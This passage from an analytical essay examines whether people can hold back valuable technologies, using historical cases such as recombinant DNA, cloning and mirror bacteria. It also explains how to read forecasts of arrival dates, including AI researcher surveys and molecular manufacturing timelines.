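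Barnett and colleagues say that only human cloning appears to be a genuine counterexample, and they explain it by timing. Cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a meaningful advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one human generation. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a benefit thirty years away is worth only 23% of the same benefit today.

That explanation is reasonable, but it contradicts the essay's claim that people have no control over the order in which technologies arrive. If they can forgo a technology for a generation when it is slow to yield benefits, they have some control over that order.

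On this account, AI is especially hard to restrain because it could in principle do any task, and a country that refused it would quickly fall behind. Barnett and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that development won't stop at tools that assist workers. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Drago replies that people threatened with replacement would be an enormous market for tools that keep them competitive, though that market would shrink as they lost their incomes.

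*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply on the Keller Substack, accepts much of technological determinism. It grants that humanity resembles a stream running downhill, but points out that there are lakes and glaciers far above the sea, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. It also argues that the route matters. The writer thinks Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India millions were driven from their homes.

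The same reply mentions the Amish, who still live without much modern technology. They are a poor counterexample to the competition argument because the United States defends them, so refusing technology doesn't leave them exposed to foreign rivals. Their refusal also doesn't stop anyone else from using it.

### Could any case refute the theory?

Drago objects that Barnett and colleagues have made their position unfalsifiable. A defender can say that a technology's advantage must have been too small or too slow if people forgo it, and large enough if they adopt it.

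The objection is right if the outcome is the only measure of a technology's advantage. A fair test would rate each technology on how far it beats the best alternative, how soon its benefits arrive and who gets them, before looking at what happened to it.

Nuclear weapons come closest to such a test, because the essay rates their advantage as orders of magnitude beyond anything else. The theory is false if it means that every capable country will build them. The weaker claim that at least one will is true, but one government's decision during a world war was enough to make it so. A defender could rescue the stronger claim by counting American protection as a substitute for a country's own weapons. But if alliances count as substitutes, sanctions and treaties probably should too, and the theory is then reduced to the claim that countries hold back when they have sufficient reason to.

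### What happened when people held back

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that restraint is common. She lists technologies that people seem to have slowed or avoided for safety or ethical reasons despite their economic value, including fracking, geoengineering and much medical research. From the 1970s to the 2000s, for example, US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace offers the list as her best guesses, so each case needs checking.

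**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that spliced together DNA from different organisms. Researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, leaving a few kinds off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and soon began to relax them. By 1978 researchers had used the technique to make human insulin in bacteria. The pause lasted about seven months and delayed the field without permanently ending any part of it.

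Nobody is known to have cloned a person, although Scottish researchers announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many countries then banned human cloning, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against it. In 2018, Chinese researchers announced that they had cloned monkeys by a similar method, using fetal cells.

**Germline editing** means changing an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants would inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, and a third child followed. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

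The restraint now looks less secure. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that researchers have edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. Making gene-edited babies is still illegal, but a New York startup, Origin Genomics, aims to prove that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*).

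The success of gene editing in patients creates some of the demand for gene-edited babies. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* explains that people whose disease has been treated this way may still pass the mutation to their children. This pressure comes more from families and investors than from rival states.

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. A treaty banning these weapons opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union was one of its sponsors, but at about the same time the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that hid weapons work behind civilian research and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and a Russian president admitted the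 truth only in 1992.

AI Impacts cites this programme as its best example of a government secretly doing what most people condemn. Ken Alibek, one of Biopreparat's senior officials, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. A ban that depends on trust can fail this way, because a country that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to cheat first. Yet the United States suffered no obvious loss from forgoing biological weapons for two decades while the Soviet Union built a huge arsenal of them. American nuclear weapons probably help to explain why.

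**Mirror bacteria.** Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in *Science* that such an organism could be catastrophic and called on researchers not to create one. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, explains that our antibodies wouldn't work against it and that the viruses and microbes that normally prey on bacteria might not detect it.

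No group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, though the EU, the United States and China have all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. Some scientists want to ban or heavily restrict the research (Cara 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*).

This restraint has required little sacrifice so far, because nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that it could become possible in ten to thirty years. Restraint will be harder to maintain as the parts become easier to make. Ireland reports that mirror versions of proteins seem to last longer in the body, which makes them attractive as drugs. The UN's scientific advisory board found in March 2026 that laboratories had already built enzymes that can copy mirror genetic material, and warned that further progress could enable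 more people to attempt a whole organism.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Can outsiders detect it? | Who could do it? | Advantage to whoever goes ahead | Substitutes | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Usually, since scientists publish | A small research community | Scientific credit at once, products within years | Few | Seven-month pause, then use under rules |
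| Human cloning | With difficulty, unless someone announces it | Few teams | Small, and decades away | Other fertility treatment | No confirmed birth |
| Germline editing | With difficulty, unless someone announces it | A growing number of laboratories | Quick for a family, slow for a country | Embryo screening, for most couples | Three known children |
| Biological weapons | Poorly | Many states | Uncertain | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Treaty in force, with one vast violation |
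| Nuclear weapons | Fairly well | Dozens of states | Very large and immediate | An ally's weapons, for some | Nine states have them |
| Mirror bacteria | Poorly | Nobody yet | None, except to someone who wants to do harm | Mirror molecules without a living cell | Not created |

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of four factors, but Barnett and colleagues are right that restraint is easier when people have a substitute or must wait a long time for the benefit. Nearly every case of successful restraint in the table had one or the other.

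Nuclear weapons programs are easier to detect than germ weapons programs, which probably explains much of the difference between the two kinds of weapon. A government that wants a nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium and large, unusual plants to produce it, so other countries often find out in time to apply pressure. A germ weapons factory, however, can look like a vaccine factory. In terms of the payoffs, detection raises *c* for a country that cheats and reassures the others.

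The number of capable actors matters because one can be enough to develop the technology. Suppose each has an independent 1% chance a year of going ahead. With three actors, the chance that none has done so after twenty years is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. With thirty, it is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. Real actors aren't independent, because scientists share norms and punishing one person deters others. But a norm that holds among a few laboratories may not hold when hundreds can do the work, which is why the UN board's warning about mirror life matters.

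A norm can also depend on very few people. According to AI Impacts, climate scientists long avoided research on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years the number of papers on it had increased more than twentyfold.

The table also omits who receives the benefit. This matters because competition pushes people towards what benefits them, which may be quite different from what would benefit everybody. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost only $1 billion to $10 billion, yet no country has deployed it. The benefit would be spread over the whole world, while whoever went ahead would take the blame. Similarly, deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines might have saved many thousands of lives by speeding up approval, but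 it isn't clear that the manufacturers would have earned more. AI Impacts considers this difference between private and public benefit the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting strong temptation.

### Delay and abandonment

Nobody can observe that a technology has been abandoned permanently, because it could still be adopted later. Human cloning has gone unused for nearly thirty years since Dolly the sheep was cloned, but that is equally consistent with permanent rejection and with adoption in 2060. A government can dismantle its nuclear weapons, as South Africa did, but its engineers will still know how to build them.

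A delay can matter even if it can't last forever, though Grace suspects that people in debates about AI treat such a delay as no delay at all. During the seven-month pause in recombinant DNA research, biologists worked out safety rules that they didn't have when it began. A longer delay can also last until people no longer have a reason to want the technology.

Perhaps the most reliable way for a technology to disappear is for other technologies to meet the same need. The United States spent about fifteen years on a nuclear-powered bomber before cancelling it in 1961. By then the country had ballistic missiles, and ordinary bombers could refuel in the air. These gave the air force the long range it had wanted, even though a nuclear-powered bomber may never fly.

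### How writers choose their cases

Mechanize's essay draws on famous failures of control. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts instead begins by searching for cases where somebody turned down a valuable technology. Such a collection can show that restraint happens and suggest why, but it can't show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has counted the failed attempts.

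The historical record is also biased. People remember the weapons that exist, but as the Verfassungsblog essay points out, those that nobody built get little attention. One example is the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Historians may also assume that an abandoned project could never have worked, and so mistake a decision for a technical failure. Both habits make restraint look rarer than it was, while secrecy makes it look more common. A writer listing successful bans in 1978 could have included the one on biological weapons, although the secret Soviet program Biopreparat was already developing them.

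AI Impacts also lists nanotechnology, "five decades ago to present", among plausible cases of restraint that it hasn't investigated. Nanotechnology may not belong on that list, because people can resist a technology only if they could otherwise have had it, and nobody has shown that more effort would have produced a nanofactory. The Verfassungsblog essay names features that seem to have led countries to give up projects on their own, including a long development path, an uncertain payoff and no profitable products along the way. Molecular manufacturing has had all three, so it could have gone unbuilt without anyone deciding to resist it.

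## What changes when a forecaster asks "when" instead of "if"?

A technology may never be built even if nobody rejects it, so a forecast needs to give both the chance that the technology ever arrives and the likely dates if it does. People who say the question is when, as Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology did about molecular manufacturing, give only the dates.

Let *p* be the chance that the technology ever arrives. Let *F*(*t*) be the chance that it arrives by year *t*, given that it arrives at some point. Then

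*P*(arrival by *t*) = *p* × *F*(*t*)

*F*(*t*) rises towards 1 over time because it leaves out every future in which the technology never comes. The full forecast includes those futures, so it rises only towards *p*. A forecaster who asks only "when" and treats the answer as the whole forecast is therefore assuming that the technology is certain to come (*p* = 1).

Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 70% chance of ever arriving and thinks that, if it does, it is as likely to come before 2050 as after. The chance of arrival by 2050 is then 35%. The overall median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, comes when *F* reaches 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. That date could be decades after 2050. If *p* were below 0.5, there would be no overall median, but the forecaster could still answer "when?" with "2050".

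Fisher and Severini draw much the same distinction among people who expect AI to transform society. "Strong" transformationalists think the change is inevitable (*p* = 1), while "weak" ones think it is probable. A strong and a weak transformationalist can still predict the same year for the change.

### Hazard rates

Another way to build a forecast is to start with the hazard rate, the chance that the technology arrives in the next short period, given that it hasn't arrived yet. At 2% a year, the chance of still waiting after thirty-five years is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. Adding up the hazard over all the years to *t* gives the cumulative hazard, *H*(*t*). When the periods are very short, the repeated multiplication becomes

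*P*(arrival by *t*) = 1 − exp(−*H*(*t*))

The probability that the technology ever arrives is *P*(ever) = 1 − exp(−cumulative hazard), with the hazard accumulated over all future time. Arrival is certain eventually if the cumulative hazard grows without limit, but the technology may never arrive if the cumulative hazard levels off.

| Hazard per year | Chance it ever arrives | Overall median | Median if it arrives |
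|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, constant | 100% | 35 years | 35 years |
| 2%, halving every 20 years | 44% | None | 16 years |
| 4%, halving every 20 years | 68% | 26 years | 13 years |
| 1/(50 + *t*), which starts at 2% and falls slowly | 100% | 50 years | 50 years |

In the second row, the cumulative hazard levels off at 0.02 × 20/ln 2, or about 0.58, so the chance that the technology ever arrives is 1 − exp(−0.58), or about 44%. Interest fades too fast for success to be certain. In the last row interest also fades, but slowly enough that the technology is certain to arrive eventually, though there is a one in ten chance that it will take more than 450 years.

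The last column shows how misleading the question "when?" can be. A forecaster who believes the hazard is constant will answer 35 years. One who accepts the second row thinks the technology will probably never come, but will give a shorter answer, 16 years, because if it comes at all, it will probably come while people are still trying.

If doubling the effort doubles the hazard, the chance of arrival rises from 44% to 68%, as the second and third rows show. When a hazard is fading, funding decisions affect both whether the technology ever arrives and when.

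### When a date passes

Suppose that in 2000 someone is 90% sure that a technology will arrive eventually, and 95% sure that it will arrive by 2020 if it arrives at all. The year 2020 ends without it. There were two ways for that to happen. Either the technology is never coming, which had a 10% chance, or it is late, which had a chance of 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%. Late arrival makes up 4.5 of the remaining 14.5 percentage points, so belief in eventual arrival should fall from 90% to about 31%. In general,

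new *p* = *p*(1 − *F*) / (1 − *pF*)

where *F* is the chance the forecaster had given to arrival by the missed date, if the technology was coming at all.

The fall is steep because the forecaster left so little room for lateness. Someone equally sure of eventual arrival, but who gave only a 50% chance that it would come in 2020 or earlier if it came at all, should lower their confidence only to 82%. Missing a vague date lowers confidence less, though a vague date is also less useful for planning.

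If *p* is 1, the formula returns 1 for any *F* below 1, so a forecaster who starts out certain stays certain after any number of misses and can only change the predicted date. The gap between the two forecasters therefore grows with each miss. If the first forecaster, now at 31%, becomes 95% sure that the technology will come by 2040 if it comes at all, and it doesn't come by then, that forecaster's probability falls to about 2%.

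Moving the date is sometimes the right response, because a missed date can show that the model of timing was wrong. According to Fisher and Severini, the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction as a guide to all technological progress, and in 1909 predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal extraction was a poor guide to timing. Someone who expected runaway progress for other reasons could reject Adams's date and keep the expectation, but those reasons would have to be good.

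We can calculate how much belief such an excuse should preserve. Suppose our forecaster, still 90% sure of eventual arrival, had allowed for two models of timing from the start. If the technology was coming, there was an 80% chance that the fast model was right, with arrival 95% likely by 2020, and a 20% chance that the slow model was right, with arrival only 10% likely by then. After the miss, belief in eventual arrival should fall to 66%, rather than the 31% implied by the fast model alone, and most of what remains should rest on the slow model. But allowing for the slow model would also have lowered the original forecast of arrival by 2020 from nearly 86% to 70%, so a forecaster who gave the higher figure can't fairly use this excuse after the miss.

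A predicted date can also move later for a legitimate reason. If the chance of arrival is a constant 2% each year, the median is always 35 years away, no matter how long people have waited. Keeping the median there is consistent only if the forecaster was sure of the 2% figure. If the forecaster initially thought 2% and 0.2% equally likely, then after 35 years without arrival, the probability that 2% is correct should fall to about 35%, and the expected wait should grow.

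Conditional forecasts should be judged separately from forecasts that give a date. If someone predicts a machine within ten years of the start of a large, well-funded programme, and nobody funds one, the prediction hasn't been tested. A prediction that the machine would exist by 2020 also assumed that somebody would pay for it, so the lack of funding counts against that prediction.

A revision deserves the most trust when the forecaster names the assumption that failed, other people can check it, and the new forecast could fail too. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved a forecast earlier. In August the group's most bullish forecaster had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. By November all of the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027. The main reason was an estimate by METR, an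 organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The forecasters calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast, less than three months old, had given that a chance below 4%. They published this failure along with their guesses about its cause. Their new date assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, a condition that the post's subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", leaves out.

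Moving the date protects a claim from evidence when forecasters explain the miss only afterward, nothing would count against their explanation, and they never lower *p*, the probability that the technology will ever arrive. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's forecast dates ran to 2020, so its supporters have had to choose between moving the date and lowering *p*.

### Surveys of AI researchers

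Surveys show how much a forecast can depend on how the question is asked. The best-known series began in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first round, which went to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the second of which covered six publication venues. In each round, some respondents were asked when machines, without human help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were asked a similar question about every occupation.

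| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for every task moved by one year between the first two rounds, then by thirteen years in the next fourteen months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The date for every occupation moved later by 28 years, then earlier by 48. The wider sample in 2023 doesn't seem to explain the second change, because researchers from the original two conferences gave similar answers to the other respondents.

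Grace (2025) defends the survey's methods in *FAQ*. She says that respondents were paid and that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, both to keep people with strong views from dominating the sample. She also mentions a fourth round in 2024, with results "coming soon". In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treated the 2023 round as the latest large survey.

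Respondents had to answer the question about tasks on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The 2047 date is therefore a conditional forecast, though people who quote it usually leave out the condition. If a respondent thinks there is a 15% chance of a disruption that would prevent such machines by 2047, a 50% chance under the survey's assumption becomes a 42.5% chance overall.

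### Years or probabilities

Grace and colleagues randomly split respondents between two ways of asking. One group named the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other group gave the chance of arrival within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, sets out the raw answers from 2023:

| Question | Median answer when asked for years | Median answer when asked for chances |
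|---|---|---|
| Every task | 50% in 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 50% in 70 years | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 |

Changing the question's wording doubled the forecast time until machines can do every task. For automating occupations, people asked to name a year gave a 50% chance of success within 70 years, while people asked about the next 50 years thought success in that time was very unlikely.

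Only the second wording lets a respondent express much doubt about whether the event will ever happen. Someone who thinks machines have a 70% chance of ever doing every job can't truthfully name a year when the chance reaches 90%. A few people may have dealt with this by entering an enormous number. The median answer for a 90% chance of automating every occupation was 100 years, but the mean was about a million years.

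Doubt that the technology will ever arrive can't fully explain the effect, though, because the same effect appears where such doubt is rare. The median respondent gave a 90% chance of AI doing a retail salesperson's job by 2073, and more than a quarter gave 100%. Yet the group asked for chances gave much later forecasts than the group asked for years. People don't seem to have settled dates in mind that both questions would reveal.

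The analysis then removes most of the doubt that respondents did express. To combine the two groups, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Every gamma curve eventually rises to 100%, so a respondent who gives a 0% chance within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50 is treated as certain of eventual arrival. The curve also has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through all three answers. In one case Adamczewski shows, a respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

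Adamczewski's replacement curves pass through every answer and barely change the overall result. But they are also distributions over dates, so they don't provide the missing *p*, which a survey would have to ask for.

### Tasks and occupations

The 69-year gap between the two medians in 2023 is odd, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey's instruction for both questions was "Think feasibility, not adoption", although some respondents may have considered adoption anyway.

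Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point to two other differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed. And before answering about all occupations, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of a job likely to be among the last to go. Picturing a particular job that is hard to automate could well make full automation seem further off.

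The missing assumption is unlikely to explain much of the gap. With the original method of averaging, the chance for every occupation reaches 20% in 2051, when the chance for every task is already a little over 50%. For the assumption alone to explain this difference, respondents would have to see a roughly 60% chance of a disaster that holds back science enough to prevent the machines by mid-century.

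Adamczewski found that the average for occupations also combines two large clusters of fitted answers for 2080 and 2100, one near zero and one near certainty. The averaged curve reaches a 50% chance in about 2110 but doesn't reach 80% until 2843. The 80% date is so late because many people's curves stay close to zero for a very long time. Averaging can produce such a late date even if no large group of researchers expects full automation in the twenty-ninth century.

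Adamczewski prefers to treat the two questions as versions of one, and to take the median of the answers instead of the mean. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He recommends quoting a range of years, partly because writers choose between the two questions' separate medians. He found seven works that quoted at least one of these medians; six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both. The combined figures are harder to cherry-pick, but they hide a disagreement between the two sets of answers that nobody has explained.

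### Asking both questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that comes closer to separating *p* from *F*. In April and May 2026 the institute asked a panel how likely it was that most of the panel's members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then in what year this would happen if it did. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a strong professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

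The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen by 2100. If it did, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these figures gives a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median in the late 2050s. This is approximate, since the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The institute's own heading, "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen by 2100. That 20% includes both later arrival and no arrival at all, so even this survey doesn't quite measure *p*.

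It also asks about the panel's future opinion, and the answers are easy to misread. The institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, and its first report presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that these are different quantities, and the institute corrected its wording. If everyone were sure that exactly 23% of the panel would choose that description, they would put the chance of a majority choosing it at zero.

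## How was a date for molecular manufacturing worked out?

Nobody has built a molecular manufacturing system, so forecasters have to estimate its date indirectly. Some writers measured how quickly computer parts were shrinking and extended the trend to the year when they would reach the size of a molecule. Chris Phoenix, who later co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, listed the steps of an imagined engineering project and guessed how long they would take. Drexler calculated how fast the finished machines would work, which is easy to confuse with when they would be built.

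### Shrinking to the size of a molecule

In 1993 Drexler told *Wired* magazine that trends in miniaturisation pointed to "remarkable results around 2015", according to a database of predictions at Elon University. Devices would shrink to molecular dimensions, and a million of the day's supercomputers would fit in a pocket. Others drew similar dates from the trend. Patrick Arnett of IBM expected transistors to reach the atomic scale in "2020 or so", according to the Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter of *Unbounding the Future*. Ralph Merkle wrote in MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (1997) that people would have to develop molecular manufacturing by about 2010 or 2020 if computer hardware was to keep improving on schedule.

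The arithmetic needs a starting size, a final size and a halving time:

years needed = halving time × log₂(starting size / final size)

A National Research Council committee estimated a date from the shrinking width of chip wires in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of the council's review of the US government's nanotechnology programme. Chip factories could then make wires 90 nanometres wide. The committee wrote that if the minimum width kept halving every five years, industry would work at the atomic scale in about 40 years, or around 2046. Eight halvings reduce 90 nanometres to about 0.35, which is roughly the spacing of atoms in a solid. Stopping at one nanometre, the size of a small molecule, gives 2038 instead, or 2022 if the width halves every two and a half years.

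If Drexler meant the width of chip features, his date required that width to halve every 2.3 years. The first Pentium chips, which went on sale in 1993, had features about 800 nanometres wide, and these would have had to shrink to one nanometre by 2015. The chip industry's own 2001 roadmap, which the National Academies reproduced, projected a much slower pace, with transistor gates shrinking from 65 nanometres in 2001 to 9 in 2016, or halving about every five years.

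Even a correct date for molecule-sized transistors wouldn't be a date for molecular manufacturing. Merkle argued that chipmakers would run out of room to improve lithography, in which they project a pattern onto a wafer with light and then etch it. He compared using it to arrange atoms to building a car by throwing tools at it from more than a mile away. Something else would therefore have to replace lithography for the trend to continue. That is a good reason to want molecular manufacturing by 2020, but not a reason to expect engineers to have it by then. The trend could slow down, or chipmakers could find some other way to improve computers.

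Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit saw part of this problem themselves. In the same chapter that quotes Arnett, they argued that nobody could refine chipmaking into molecular manufacturing, because chipmakers add and remove atoms in bulk, without regard to where each one goes. They compared chipmaking tools to bulldozers, which can at most help build the factory that makes wristwatches. Chemists can already make small molecules, so their challenge is to build larger structures.

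An experiment from around 2003 shows how far apart the two skills are. Researchers in Australia covered a silicon crystal with a single layer of hydrogen atoms, removed chosen hydrogens with the tip of a scanning probe microscope, and used the gaps to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in the crystal. In one sense they had taken miniaturisation to its limit, but they could put only one element into one kind of crystal, on a surface they had first made almost perfectly flat. A nanofactory would have to make and break many kinds of bonds, in three dimensions, while building up a solid object.

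Merkle didn't think the trend settled the date. He called extrapolation a debatable way to forecast technology and objected that such trends suggest an "ordained schedule" on which nanotechnology will appear whatever people do. He wrote that "nothing could be further from the truth" and that how long it took would depend a lot on when people started.

### Phoenix's schedule

*Ten-Year Assembler Timeline and Weather Forecast* (Phoenix, 2002) is the fullest attempt to count the steps. Phoenix assumed that an assembler was possible and asked only when it would come. He also wrote that it was "impossible to give a sensible timeline", because too many things could cause delay, many of them unrelated to technology. He thought politics mattered a lot more than technology. If the wrong people believed that assemblers were impossible, they could hold up the research for years or decades. An assembler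 would have to wait until it was fairly trivial to build if nobody tried sooner.

Then he worked out a timeline. He started from a simple assembler that Merkle had designed to build with carbon and hydrogen, and assumed that there was "nothing fundamentally wrong" with it. That left four steps:

1. Refine Merkle's design or find a better one.
2. Solve all the sub-problems.
3. Put the best solutions together and test them.
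4. Use the crude assembler that results to build a more useful one.

He thought the work on the sub-problems might take only a few years if 10,000 or more researchers tried many solutions at once. A government willing to spend a few billion dollars could probably have an assembler in well under a decade, perhaps five to eight years. He said the United States, China, Japan and Europe could do it.

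The budget looks small for that many people. If 10,000 researchers worked on the sub-problems for three years, $3 billion would pay for $100,000 per person per year, including equipment, and leave nothing for the other steps. Phoenix expected the effort to need resources similar to those of the Manhattan Project, but that project cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars, or more than $20 billion in 2002 prices.

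Phoenix also asked what would happen if no government tried. He supposed that a company would start once it could be reasonably sure of success within three years for $100 million. He guessed that the necessary technologies would take ten years to mature, a figure he said he had pulled "out of the air", and that somebody would need five more years to make a convincing business case. If that didn't happen either, he thought progress in other fields would eventually make the job easy enough for a small team.

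| Who builds it | What has to happen first | Timing counted from 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| A government | It decides to spend a few billion dollars | 5–8 years after the decision |
| A company | Other technologies mature, then somebody makes the business case | Start in 2017, finish by about 2020 |
| A small team | Other fields supply nearly everything | Assemblers commonplace by 2032, or 2042 at the latest |

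He concluded that an assembler might arrive in less than ten years (before 2012), would likely arrive in fifteen (2017), and would almost certainly arrive within thirty (by 2032).

The middle date doesn't follow from the schedules. A company following Phoenix's timetable would only be starting its project in 2017. An assembler was likely by then only if a government was likely to pay for one or the commercial guesses were too slow. Phoenix gave no probability that any government would pay. He suspected the United States wouldn't be tempted for another year or two, and added that he had no way of knowing. His forecast of five to eight years assumes that a government pays, but his closing dates have no such condition, so they depend on a political guess he never stated.

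He also treated the sub-problems as a matter of money and staff, but the odds depend on whether researchers need all of the solutions or just one. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit had argued that forecasters who know how often projects run late can still be too pessimistic, because many teams were trying different routes and the fastest would finish sooner than the average. This is true when only one route has to succeed. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of succeeding within ten years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. But an assembler needs every one of its parts to work. If it has ten independent sub-problems, each with a 90% chance of being solved in time, the chance that all ten are solved is only 35%. Trying several solutions to each sub-problem improves the odds, as Phoenix intended, but the project still has to wait for the slowest sub-problem to be solved.

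*Unbounding the Future* also gives a date, despite saying that timetables "can't be calculated from the laws of nature" and that nobody knew when the technology would come. At the end of the same chapter, it estimates that general-purpose assemblers will likely arrive in the early decades of the twenty-first century, perhaps in the first. It suggests that people hoping for the benefits assume the technology is far off, and that people preparing for the dangers assume it is imminent.

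### How fast the finished machines would run

Drexler's *Nanosystems* contains much more careful numbers than any of these forecasts. Besides the one-kilogram object assembled in under 10,000 seconds, GiveWell's list includes machines that position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, and a set of factories that doubles itself in 10,000 seconds. Drexler also calculated that their products could include computers performing 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt.

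About 5 × 10¹⁵ devices, each placing a million atoms a second, would have to work in parallel to make the kilogram in that time. Freitas and Merkle report in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the robot arm in *Nanosystems* has about 4 million atoms, and they allow about 10 million for the arm and its supports together. If they were all carbon, 5 × 10¹⁵ arms with their supports would weigh about a gram.

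Nobody could build that many one at a time, so the machines would have to build each other. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler estimated that a replicating system would need fewer than 150 million atoms, and assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds. If it made one copy after another and the copies did nothing, there would be 36 of them after ten hours. If every copy also made copies, the number would double 36 times in those ten hours, and

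2³⁶ ≈ 68.7 billion

In less than a day, Drexler wrote, the machines would weigh a ton, if they didn't run out of chemicals first.

The speed of a million atoms a second is an assumption about an advanced machine. Drexler supported it by pointing out that the fastest enzymes process almost a million molecules a second, and that a very short arm can swing back and forth very quickly. But such an enzyme repeats a single reaction, while an assembler would have to follow instructions and change tools. A first machine that placed one atom a second would need about 32 years to copy itself.

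J. Storrs Hall assumed slower replication in *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems* (1999). His simple system takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to reproduce. He wanted enough copies to carry out 10²⁰ reactions a second in total, which takes 60 generations, or about 69 days.

We can write the date on which large-scale production begins as

*T* + *nτ*

where *T* is the date of the first working replicator, *n* is the number of doublings and *τ* is the time each one takes. Drexler and Hall were calculating *nτ*. If somebody switched on the first replicator on 1 January 2040, Drexler's assumptions would give 68 billion of them that evening, and Hall's machines would reach their target on about 10 March. The disagreement between them moves the date by ten weeks. Uncertainty about *T* could easily move it by fifty years, and nothing in either calculation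 reduces that uncertainty. The sums would come out the same for a replicator built in 1990 or in 2190.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology separated the stages more clearly in 2005. It counted digital control of precise molecular assembly as one milestone, which it thought researchers had almost reached, and the ability of such systems to build more of themselves as the next. The doubling would start only at the second milestone, so doubling times can't be used to estimate how long it will take to get there from the first.

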